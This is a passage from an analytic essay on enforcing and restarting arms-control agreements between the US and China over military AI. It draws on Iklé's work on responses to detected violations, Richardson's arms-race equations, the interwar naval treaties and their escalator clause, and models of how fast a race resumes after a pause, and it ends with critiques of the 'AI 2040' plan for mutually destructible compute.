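A dispute over the Shenzhen understanding would skip suspension and formal withdrawal almost entirely, and those steps take time and force a government to explain itself. The understanding has no built-in delay. By contrast, the INF Treaty ended eight months after Pompeo's ultimatum in December 2018, and the two sides used some of that time to negotiate, though they failed.

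The pledge would not have provided for inspections, either. When inspections under New START stopped, American planners went from knowing how many warheads a Russian missile carried to estimating it. American and Chinese planners have never had comparable knowledge about each other's military AI, so they are presumably already planning for bad cases. The end of the pledge would add less uncertainty than the end of a verified treaty, but the two governments would lose one of their few occasions to ask each other questions.

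Those occasions can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Messmer, like Vaynman and Volpe, thinks limits on behaviour could avoid the problem of inspecting software. The 2015 pledge was such a limit, and it seems to have held as long as Beijing expected a penalty for breaking it.

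## When a rival matches, and when it does not

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement can respond in many ways. In 2015, Beijing seems to have feared sanctions, and nobody expected the United States to start stealing Chinese trade secrets for American companies. Matching the violation, by developing or fielding the same kind of capability, is the response most likely to lead to an arms race. In the few well-documented cases, governments mostly matched when they already had a use for the weapon and responded in other ways when they didn't.

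### After detection

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an article called "After Detection—What?" American and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and experts were arguing about how well instruments could detect an explosion. Iklé thought they were neglecting the other half of the problem, which was what would happen after a violation was detected. Even near-certain discovery won't deter a government tempted to cheat if it expects the other side to do nothing.

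Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed four consequences that a violator might fear: world opinion could turn against it, and the injured country could react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or take measures that go beyond that. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short", and thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

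Military measures that only restore the old balance are also a weak deterrent. A violator gets ahead if it escapes notice, and if caught, it is no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, the injured state must therefore show that it is willing to spend more on arms than it would have without the agreement and to accept more intense military competition.

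In the model of cheating set out earlier, the detection rate needed to deter a violation depends heavily on how the rival responds. With a modest prize, an 11 percent yearly chance of detection was enough, but only because the rival always ended the agreement after a discovery. If the rival acts on only half of its discoveries and lets the other violations continue, the required rate doubles to 22 percent for the modest prize and rises from 33 to 67 percent for the large one. A harsher response that leaves the violator with nothing each year, instead of 1 point, lowers the required rates to 7 and 22 percent.

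An injured state has roughly six choices, and it can combine them.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the violation | The Allies' tolerance of German rearmament after the First World War |
| Protest | British and American complaints to Gorbachev about germ weapons |
| Sanction | American sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan |
| Defend, by making the forbidden weapon less useful | Vaccines and protective masks against germ weapons |
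| Match | The American missile test after the INF Treaty ended |
| Exceed | The vote in Congress in July 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent |

Ignoring a violation has a bad reputation, mostly because of Germany between the world wars. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew Germany was breaking its limits but lacked the political will to enforce them. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent as large as the British one, far beyond what Versailles allowed. Many people in Britain thought by then that the treaty had been unfair, which made the violations easier to forgive. A US-China agreement would be a bargain between equals, so neither public would be likely to feel guilty about its terms.

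It is difficult to get other countries to help punish a violator. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's, because those violations didn't threaten them. Many allies also doubted American evidence, especially after Washington failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxins as weapons in Asia. Roberts suspected that some found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. European governments that trade heavily with China could easily do the same if Washington accused China of fielding forbidden drones near Taiwan. The UN Security Council, which Roberts saw as a possible enforcer, could not act because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

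The United States could still impose its own sanctions. But the most relevant penalty is restricting China's access to advanced chips, and the United States already does part of that, so it has less left to impose.

### Richardson's arms race

The best-known mathematical account of matching comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Let x be country A's level of arms and y country B's. Richardson described how the two levels change over time:

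dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms grow. A adds arms in proportion to B's arms, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term ax is what Richardson called fatigue. Arms cost money, so the more A has, the harder it is to add more. The constant g is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make A arm even if B had nothing. In the second equation, l, b and h do the same for B.

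The two countries stop adding arms when both speeds are zero. A's level is then (bg + kh) / (ab − kl), and B's is (ah + lg) / (ab − kl). If grievances are positive, the two countries settle at these levels only if

ab > kl

The race dies down only if the product of the two countries' restraint coefficients (ab) is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients (kl). When B adds one unit, A eventually adds k/a units in response, and B then answers with kl/ab units. If kl/ab is less than 1, each round of responses is smaller than the one before, and if it is more than 1, the rounds keep growing.

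Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = 1 and g = 1. The resting level for each is then 1 / (1 − k), which is 2 when k = 0.5 and 5 when k = 0.8. At k = 1 there is no resting level, and both countries keep arming forever. A modest increase in how strongly two rivals react to each other can therefore greatly increase how much they build.

A violation doesn't have to start an endless race in this model. Suppose k is 0.5, both countries are at their resting level of 2, and B secretly builds up to 4. A starts adding arms once it finds out, but B finds its larger arsenal hard to sustain, and both eventually return to 2. Anger over the broken agreement might raise both grievance terms permanently, say from 1 to 2. Both countries would then level off at 4 instead of 2.

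Secrecy is more dangerous because A reacts to what it thinks B has. Suppose k is 0.8, and each country believes the other has 25 percent more arms than it does. Each then behaves as if k were 1, and the resting level disappears. If only A makes this mistake, the race still settles, but at 10 for A and 9 for B instead of 5 for each.

Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals, too. Wohlstetter (1974) checked 51 predictions that two American defence secretaries had given Congress about future Soviet forces. After the "missile gap" scare around 1960, when Americans had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, the secretaries' predictions tended to be too low. This differs from the usual account of the Cold War, in which American planners exaggerated Soviet forces and then built up their own in response.

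Richardson acknowledged that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are also harder to apply to military AI, because x and y need a unit. A navy can count its rival's attack drones, but nobody has a good unit for how well a battle-planning model plans.

### Do rivals really react to each other?

Richardson compared the equations with the military spending of the two alliances that later fought the First World War. From 1908 to 1914 their spending grew roughly exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race. But spending could have grown the same way if each alliance had responded only to its own arms makers and generals, or if both had feared some third country.

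Later researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by testing whether one country's arms help predict changes in the other's. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, concludes that evidence for stable equations of this kind is limited. India and Pakistan were the most promising exception. There was some evidence that each country's military spending responded consistently to the other's between 1962 and 1997, but this pattern seemed to break down afterward, around the time both became open nuclear powers.

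The results also depend heavily on choices researchers must make, such as which exchange rate to use and whether to count money or warheads. Smith warns that researchers can adjust these until the results match what they already believed. So the tests have not shown that rivals ignore each other. A state may respond to a new weapon by moving money from tanks to air defence, which would not show up in its total budget. Smith's example of an unequal race is the one between castle builders and makers of siege weapons, who reacted to each other without building the same thing.

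Another view is that governments arm mostly for domestic reasons. In 1990 the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas called the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Armed forces want new equipment, companies want contracts, engineers want to see what they can build, and politicians want jobs in their districts. The American defence secretary Harold Brown made a similar complaint about Soviet spending in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The Soviet germ weapons programme fits this view quite well, since a scientist and a general who both needed funding seem to have done much to start it.

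The two views imply different policies. If states react to each other, matching a violation will provoke the violator, and restraint may calm it. If domestic interests drive the budget, neither matching nor restraint will change much. Both views are probably partly right, since officers and companies that already want a weapon can get funding much more easily after a rival has cheated. This would explain why the United States was able to test a ground-launched missile within weeks of leaving the INF Treaty, but did not revive a germ weapons programme that its officials had judged to be of little use.

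### Japan and the naval treaties

The naval treaties between the world wars illustrate both views and include a rare attempt to decide in advance how to match a country that exceeds the limits. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Japan could keep 3 tons for every 5 that the United States and Britain each kept. A new battleship could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches, and the five countries agreed to build hardly any for ten years. In 1930 a treaty signed in London extended that pause and limited the American, British and Japanese fleets of smaller warships.

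Japan cheated in a small way while it was still a party to the naval treaty. Its Myōkō-class cruisers came out about a tenth heavier than the 10,000 tons allowed. It declared its next large cruisers, the Mogami class, at 8,500 tons, but they were much heavier. Their designers had also planned for the navy to replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones later. No other navy answered these violations in kind, at least partly because foreign spies could count the ships but had no way to weigh them, so none knew how large the violations were.

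Many Japanese naval officers considered the 5-to-3 ratio a humiliation, and the navy also competed with the army for money. American policy strengthened their case. In June 1933 Franklin Roosevelt put $238 million of public works money into warships, largely to create jobs during the Depression. The next March, Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to the treaty limits after years of staying below them. The treaties allowed all of this, and much of it was done for domestic reasons, but Japanese naval leaders saw it as a threat.

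On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936, after the other powers refused to let it have a fleet as large as theirs. By then its engineers had been working for more than a year on the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built.

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March 1936. It dropped the ratios but kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches. The signatories expected trouble, so they included two ways to raise these limits. If Japan or Italy had not accepted the smaller guns by April 1937, the gun limit would return to 16 inches. And if a country outside the treaty built or ordered a ship above the limits, each member could exceed them too, as far as its security required, after notifying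 the other members and consulting them for three months. Historians call this the escalator clause.

Japan refused to limit its battleships to 14-inch guns. The United States then put 16-inch guns on its new battleships, but Britain kept 14-inch guns for its next ships because it had already committed to them.

Japan laid the keel of the Yamato in November 1937, ten months after its treaty obligations had ended, so the ship was legal. Japan still tried hard to hide it. Workers hung screens of matting around the dock at Kure, and the navy listed the ship's 18.1-inch guns as 16-inch even in its own records. Planners had chosen a size, about 64,000 tons, that the United States would find awkward to match, because a comparable American ship would have been too wide for the Panama Canal.

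Rumours reached the other navies anyway. On February 5, 1938, the three treaty members asked Japan to promise that it would not exceed the limits, and said they would assume it was exceeding them if it did not answer by February 20. Japan declined on February 12 and said it had no intention of threatening anyone. The three governments gave formal notice on March 31, consulted for the required three months, and raised the limit to 45,000 tons on June 30. Britain announced that it would stop at 40,000 for the time being. The United States designed its Iowa class for 45,000, and the first of these ships entered service in February 1943.

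The three governments matched a ship whose size they did not know, and their main evidence was Japan's refusal to answer. They were right that Japan was exceeding the limits but underestimated the excess by almost 20,000 tons. For most of the war, American intelligence also mistakenly believed that the Yamato had 16-inch guns.

The ships they built in response mattered less than they expected. American carrier aircraft sank the Yamato's sister ship, the Musashi, in October 1944 and the Yamato herself in April 1945, and no Iowa-class battleship ever fought either of them. The large expansion that Congress approved in July 1940 was more useful, because it included many aircraft carriers. Congress voted for it a month after Germany had defeated France, so it was not simply a response to Japan.

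The escalator clause worked rather well. It gave the three governments a legal way to respond without abandoning their treaty, required them to consult first, and kept the increase fairly small. War ended the arrangement in September 1939. An AI agreement could use a similar clause, for example to let Washington and Beijing raise a shared limit on autonomous drones if Russia exceeded it. But such a clause needs a numerical limit, like those the 1936 treaty set on tonnage and gun size, so it would not work for a promise to keep humans involved in major operations.

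### The alleged Chinese nuclear tests

A current dispute between the United States and China has so far gone differently. Both signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. Neither has ratified it, and it has never come into force, but both say they have stopped testing. The United States carried out its last known nuclear explosion in 1992 and China in 1996.

On October 30, 2025, shortly before meeting Xi, Trump announced that "because of other countries testing programs" he had ordered the military to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". The process would begin immediately, according to the text that the American Institute of Physics published. Trump was explicitly announcing a policy of matching. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any nuclear explosion, said the tests would not include one. Fortune (2025) quoted him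 as calling them "system tests".

The administration did not settle on Wright's version. CNN reported that Energy Department officials planned to talk the White House out of explosive tests. The department disputed this, and a White House official said nothing had been ruled out.

Washington then gave more detail about the Chinese testing it said it was responding to. On February 6, 2026, DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said that China had muffled its tests in large underground cavities. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests.

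The public evidence doesn't settle whether China conducted a nuclear test. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected two tremors twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal consistent with an explosion, but it warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern and could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

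Muffling a test makes its original size even harder to judge. An American scientific panel estimated in 2012 that a cavity in hard rock like that at China's test site could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Other governments had not confirmed the allegation when PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, reviewed it that month.

In February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that "equal basis" presumes "a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set that standard, SpaceWar reported. Yeaw ruled out a return to the huge atmospheric tests of the 1950s but gave no date for a new test. If the United States doesn't know how large the Chinese explosion was, though, it can't know what an equal one would be, which is the same difficulty the three naval powers had in 1938.

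The clearest American response since then has been to improve detection of nuclear tests. On September 30, 2026, the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and recorded the results with seismometers, gas samplers and other instruments. NNSA (2026) said the aim was to detect muffled tests of the kind it says China carried out. A week later, CNN reported that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China had raised first (as told in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). By then, a little over eleven months after Trump's order, no American nuclear explosion was publicly known, though a very small one might have escaped notice.

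The United States has a good military reason not to match a rival's nuclear testing. It has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, compared with Russia's 715 and China's 45, so American scientists almost certainly understand these weapons best. China would therefore have the most to learn if everyone resumed full-scale testing, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, argued. Supporters of testing reply that China and Russia are already learning while the United States holds back. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) stresses that Trump was responding to violations by both countries. The Carnegie argument seems stronger if the alleged Chinese test was as small as the tremors suggest, because a tiny explosion can help with safety checks and a few simple designs, but larger tests would teach China much more.

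How the comparison applies to AI depends on which side has more to learn. A state that is ahead because of experience should be reluctant to reopen a competition in which its rival can gain experience quickly. The United States leads in advanced models, but China makes far more drones, so each might have reason to match its rival in one area and hold back in the other.

### Autonomous weapons and the argument from the rival

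Public opinion could push a democratic government to match a rival, even though most people say they oppose weapons that choose their own targets. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, 61 percent were opposed. But these polls ask only whether people approve of such weapons, without mentioning what other countries are doing.

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in two survey experiments, published in 2016, in which he gave randomly assigned groups of Americans different descriptions of a situation and compared their answers. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use such weapons when that would protect American troops.

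Opposition to autonomous weapons in the United States is probably less firm than polls indicate, and proof of a Chinese violation could weaken it quickly. But participants in these experiments didn't read about a broken agreement, which might make people angrier or make them want to repair it. The results are ten years old, cover one country and measure opinions, which governments often ignore on weapons policy. We can learn little from them about China, whose leaders don't need voters' approval to build a weapon.

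Officials in each country cite the other when they explain their military policy. The Pentagon's first AI strategy, published in 2019, gave Chinese and Russian investment as one reason to work faster. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not expect Russia and China to keep their promises. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator drone programme in 2023, she presented it as a response to China's advantage in "mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of using new technology to pursue "absolute military superiority". Chinese military writers had already studied the Third Offset, an American plan from about 2014 to stay ahead of China and Russia through technology.

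This is stronger evidence that each side watches the other than that one side's programme caused the other's, because officials who want money have good reason to mention the rival. Replicator's designers were also learning from the war in Ukraine, and they responded to China's missiles and ships with cheap drones, which is closer to an offset than to a match.

The strongest American reaction to Chinese AI has been to restrict the chips that China can buy. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces how this policy changed. From the 1990s Washington allowed sales for civilian use and blocked those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Chinese companies became more closely tied to the state and the armed forces, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones and moved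 toward restricting the whole country, most sharply in October 2022. This explanation is plausible, though Kot acknowledges that it rests on a single case. It suggests that Washington can react strongly to ambiguity alone, before anyone has broken an agreement.

### Why matching may be a poor answer to a covert AI programme

Suppose American intelligence discovers that a Chinese institute is training a battle-planning model that an agreement forbids. It may know roughly how many chips the institute is using, but it probably won't know how well the model plans, whether officers trust it or whether it will ever be used outside the laboratory. An American programme to match the model needs a target, and planners who can't measure the model's performance will tend to aim for the best it could plausibly achieve. If China later discovered the American programme, its planners would have to guess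 in the same way.

The accusation could also be wrong. In the earlier example, where analysts thought cheating 10 percent likely before the alarm went off, half of all alarms were false. If Washington matched after every alarm, half the time it would be the first to break the agreement. Defensive measures carry much less of this risk. The United States could move its ships more often, feed false signals to Chinese sensors and spread its supplies among more bases. These steps would be legal under almost any agreement, and useful even if the forbidden model didn't exist.

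Defence has limits. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that only defences run by AI could react fast enough to an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. If so, the defender would need autonomous interceptors, and their software could closely resemble the software the agreement bans. Dodge and Hochberg add that a state that keeps to a treaty learns less about the forbidden weapon than one that cheats, which makes a defence harder to design. They want the United States to move as fast as possible. Their point about learning is serious, but it mainly supports building and testing a few copies of the weapon, which falls well short of fielding it.

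The case for matching is strongest when the forbidden advantage is speed. If Chinese drones could attack without waiting for approval, American drones that had to wait might lose every encounter, and camouflage would not help. Matching would also be easy, because the navy might need only to change a setting. But American commanders presumably want a person to approve strikes partly because machines make mistakes, and a Chinese decision to drop human approval would not make American machines more reliable. A narrower response would be to let drones defend themselves without approval but still require it for attacks on crewed ships.

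Even a well-judged match might fail to deter, because the other side has to see it. In 1938 Japanese officials could read about the new American battleships in the newspapers. Beijing would have no reason to reconsider if the United States trained a matching model in secret, and even a public announcement would give Beijing only an unverified claim. The United States could fly a swarm of drones in a public exercise to show that it had caught up. Chinese officers would then know roughly how many drones there were, but they would still have to guess what the software could do.

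## How fast a race restarts

The speed of a new race depends heavily on what each side could build while the agreement held. After the INF Treaty ended, the United States could test a missile within weeks because the treaty had allowed research, but deploying one took years.

An AI agreement might stop both countries from training more capable models but let them keep building data centres for ordinary business. If the agreement then broke down, both would restart training with far more compute than they had when they stopped.

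### A model of catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of how fast a race restarts. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. The follower then secretly resumes. Its catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the leader, which is still observing the pause.

The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. If G is the gap between the two countries, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap it closes each month by copying, its speed is

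a + δG

and, as long as a stays constant, its catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

A follower slows down as it catches up with a paused leader, because the leader is producing nothing new to copy. In Gan's main example, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, and the slowdown means it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

But a does not stay constant, because compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The follower's own research could therefore double in speed every year. Although the gap in capability stays the same, the follower catches up in 8.61 months if it starts cheating after one year of compliance, and in 5.74 months if it starts after two.

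The leader is safe if it can restart before the follower catches up:

min(D + ℓ, R) < catch-up time

The leader's exposure is the shorter of its response time, D + ℓ, and the time left in the pause, R. D is the delay before the leader detects the violation, and ℓ is the time it then needs to restart its own programme. R matters because the leader will restart when the pause ends even if it has noticed nothing.

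Suppose the pause lasts 24 months, and the leader needs six months to detect a violation and three to respond.

| Cheating starts | Response time | Pause remaining | Exposure | Catch-up time | Leader restarts in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 months | 24 months | 9 months | 12 months | Yes |
| After 6 months | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 10.25 months | Yes |
| After 12 months | 9 months | 12 months | 9 months | 8.61 months | No |
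| After 18 months | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months | 7.10 months | Yes |

Inspectors who are fast enough on the first day are too slow a year later, even if they work just as well. The dangerous period runs from about month 11 to month 16. After that, the follower no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends.

A longer pause delays that late protection. If compute kept doubling every six months for five years, the same equations would give a catch-up time of about one month at the end of that period. Inspectors would have to find a covert programme and the leader would have to restart its own within weeks.

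Gan calculated the 81 percent by assuming a six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The more useful result is that the catch-up time falls as long as compute grows.

A follower that overtakes a paused rival can still lose the race. In one of Gan's runs, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never notices. The follower passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The violation matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, it might use a better model to find weaknesses in American military networks.

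### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan also asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the rival doesn't answer in time, and 1 if both race. If q is the chance that the rival catches a cheater in time, compliance pays when

2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which requires q to be at least 32 percent. This is a modest requirement, as in the earlier model of cheating. But the monitors have to reach 32 percent within the catch-up time, and when that time halves, they have to find violations twice as fast.

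At the start of the pause, sufficient monitoring takes 0.86 points from each country, leaving 1.64, which is better than racing. After 24 months it takes 1.80 points and leaves 0.70, which is worse. Both countries would then rather race than accept the inspections, even if neither has cheated. In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring took half as many points, the agreement would stay worthwhile until month 31.8, and if it took twice as many, the countries would never sign.

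The points in this model are invented, as they were in the earlier one, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative. A one-month delay in restarting moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If both countries commit to doing the same safety research, with inspections to confirm it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 because compliance becomes more valuable.

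Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. If the two countries are equally capable, whichever cheats takes the lead immediately. The agreement can then hold only if a short lead would not be decisive.

### Notice periods and construction times

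A state that openly withdraws from an agreement gives its rival time to prepare. New START required only three months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years, which suited battleships because they took longer than that to build.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the compute used to train a model. Finke imagines that China and the NATO countries have signed such an agreement, and that a country outside it then obtains enough chips for the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave before the data centre is finished. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke chose the shorter figure to be safe.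 In a collection of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

This is a sensible way to choose a number for threats from outside, but it fits the United States and China less well. Both already have large data centres running commercial models. If one of them left the agreement, it might only have to move chips from serving customers to training. That could take much less than four months, unless the agreement had made the switch difficult.

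A long notice period also has a drawback if the departing state is dishonest. In Gan's example, a follower that gave a year's notice and secretly started training the same day could catch up before the year ended, unless it started on the first day of the pause. With four months' notice, a follower that did this during the first two years of the pause could not catch up before the notice period ended, but its rival would have less time to prepare. Long notice is therefore safer only if inspections continue until the last day.

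In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, published a draft agreement with terms intended to keep a race from restarting quickly. The agreement would have no end date. A state could withdraw on the usual "supreme interests" grounds, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During those months, it would have to help the agreement's technical body certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves.

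A state that wanted to leave to build such AI could never meet that condition. It could leave the organisation but would still be bound by the limits. The draft gives it a reason to cooperate by noting that cooperation helps the other members avoid taking protective action against it. The clause would largely solve the problem of a sudden restart, but governments that insist on a real right to withdraw may refuse to sign it. Finke thinks states' views of the risks and benefits will change faster for AI than for other subjects, so members will want a plausible way to withdraw.

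If an agreement has a fixed term, the race could effectively restart before the agreement ends. Finke notes that companies expecting it to lapse on a known date can spend the last months preparing to train as soon as it does.

### The AI 2040 proposal

The most detailed argument about restarting a race concerns AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the group. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. It mainly aims to avoid superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything, before anyone knows how to control it. Because it also proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China, it has to deal with what happens if that agreement breaks down.

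The scenario treats an intelligence explosion as the greatest danger. AI systems would take over AI research and build better systems, which would then do the next round of research even faster. This would happen in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They publish their AI research, put inspectors in each other's data centres, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and create superintelligence only in 2040.

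The deal slows the search for better algorithms but lets companies keep adding chips. The paper gives two main reasons for this. A covert programme can copy an algorithm, but it can't copy a building full of chips. The paper also argues that large models that reason in readable text are easier to check than smaller models that use more efficient but unreadable methods.

Chips built while an agreement holds would still be there if it failed, as Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). In the Plan A scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. By Davidson's account, Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion would be about 25 times (5²) faster at the start of 2033 than in 2030, and roughly 600 times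 (5⁴) faster by 2040.

Kokotajlo gave a lower figure in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. He guessed that ten times as much compute would make research about three times faster. Gan's assumption implies nearly the same speedup, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. The table shows how long an explosion would take under each estimate if it would otherwise have taken a year.

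| The deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if tenfold compute means 5 times faster | Duration if it means 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Even the lower estimate leaves little time for diplomacy. But both estimates apply one rule across a 10,000-fold increase, and nobody has evidence that it holds that far. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a laboratory has. If an experiment needs a week to produce results, more compute won't produce them sooner. If just 5 percent of the year's work were like this, the explosion would take at least 18 days. Davidson's 14 hours therefore looks too short, but a race that takes weeks would still be much faster than one that takes a year.

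Algorithms would build up along with chips. Companies could keep discovering algorithms that the deal forbids them to use, and would have to publish them. Davidson notes that a government could use all of these algorithms on the day it broke the deal. By then, more countries and companies would also have enough compute to start a race, so each government would have more rivals to fear.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and was almost certain to end in disaster, speeding it up does little extra harm. If a shortage of compute would have prevented one, the deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. Many people doubt the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found the scenario so implausible that he was "not sure where to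 start".

How fast a race restarts also depends on how long the deal lasted. Plan A expects any treaty to fail eventually. It says that even a well-run version of the main alternative, a complete halt to frontier development, would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It is more hopeful about its own proposal, but if that also lasted about a decade, it would break down when the accumulated compute was near its peak. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the Plan A team puts the chance of the world adopting something like the plan at only 5 to 20 percent, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world does.

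### Destroying the chips

The plan's remedy is to make the new compute easy to destroy. If the deal fails, every data centre built under it is destroyed, and both countries return to roughly the compute they had before. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Under a plan that Mowshowitz discusses, each country could disable the other's new data centres remotely, and the chips in them would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the rival. In case someone sabotaged these mechanisms, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country moved to seize the other's chips, the owner would destroy them first. Mowshowitz quotes a sceptic who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting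 thousands of Chinese data centres, but he doesn't think this is among the harder parts of the plan.

The first of Davidson's three objections is that detection might take days, by which time the race could be over. This is Gan's condition on a much shorter timescale, since a one-week response is too slow if the race takes four days. Even if the race were not over, the cheating country could copy its new models and algorithms to another site before losing its data centres, and would start the next race ahead.

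The second objection is that the cheating country could prevent the destruction by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanisms and flying in troops to defend the data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up and kept some data centres near China and others near the United States, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help.

Davidson's third objection, which he considers the most serious, is that a government might choose not to carry out the destruction. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a violation, because that government would lose its own data centres in return. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. After mutual destruction, they would have 80 and 8 percent of the much smaller amount left. If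 Washington cheated, Beijing could punish it only by accepting a far worse position in the race that followed. The chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them would also have to be destroyed, and by 2040 those would make up most of the economy.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), another critique, adds that nobody would know when to act. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the sign of a forbidden AI project might be a disagreement among experts. A government could also use the mechanism when nobody had cheated. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, Beijing might gain by destroying both sides' chips. And the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before it leads to the destruction of chips. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company's new training method alarms American regulators, and the two presidents bargain and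 threaten until they agree on a ban.

One of the plan's authors replied briefly that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. The author thought that muddling through with open research and destructible chips would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but an ordinary compliance dispute could still put both economies in danger.

Davidson raised the build-up problem in comments on a draft before publication, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* later called his criticism constructive. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that mutual destruction was a fail-safe, and that Plan A could go ahead without it but would be riskier. He expected governments to use it only as a last resort, because the whole economy would crash, and argued that it was less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at each other's data centres. This explains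 why the mechanism is better than nothing, but it doesn't answer the third objection. The plan needs governments to act within days, and a government that dreads the crash has a strong reason to wait. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, accepts that adding so much compute is a good idea only if both verification and mutual destruction are reliable.

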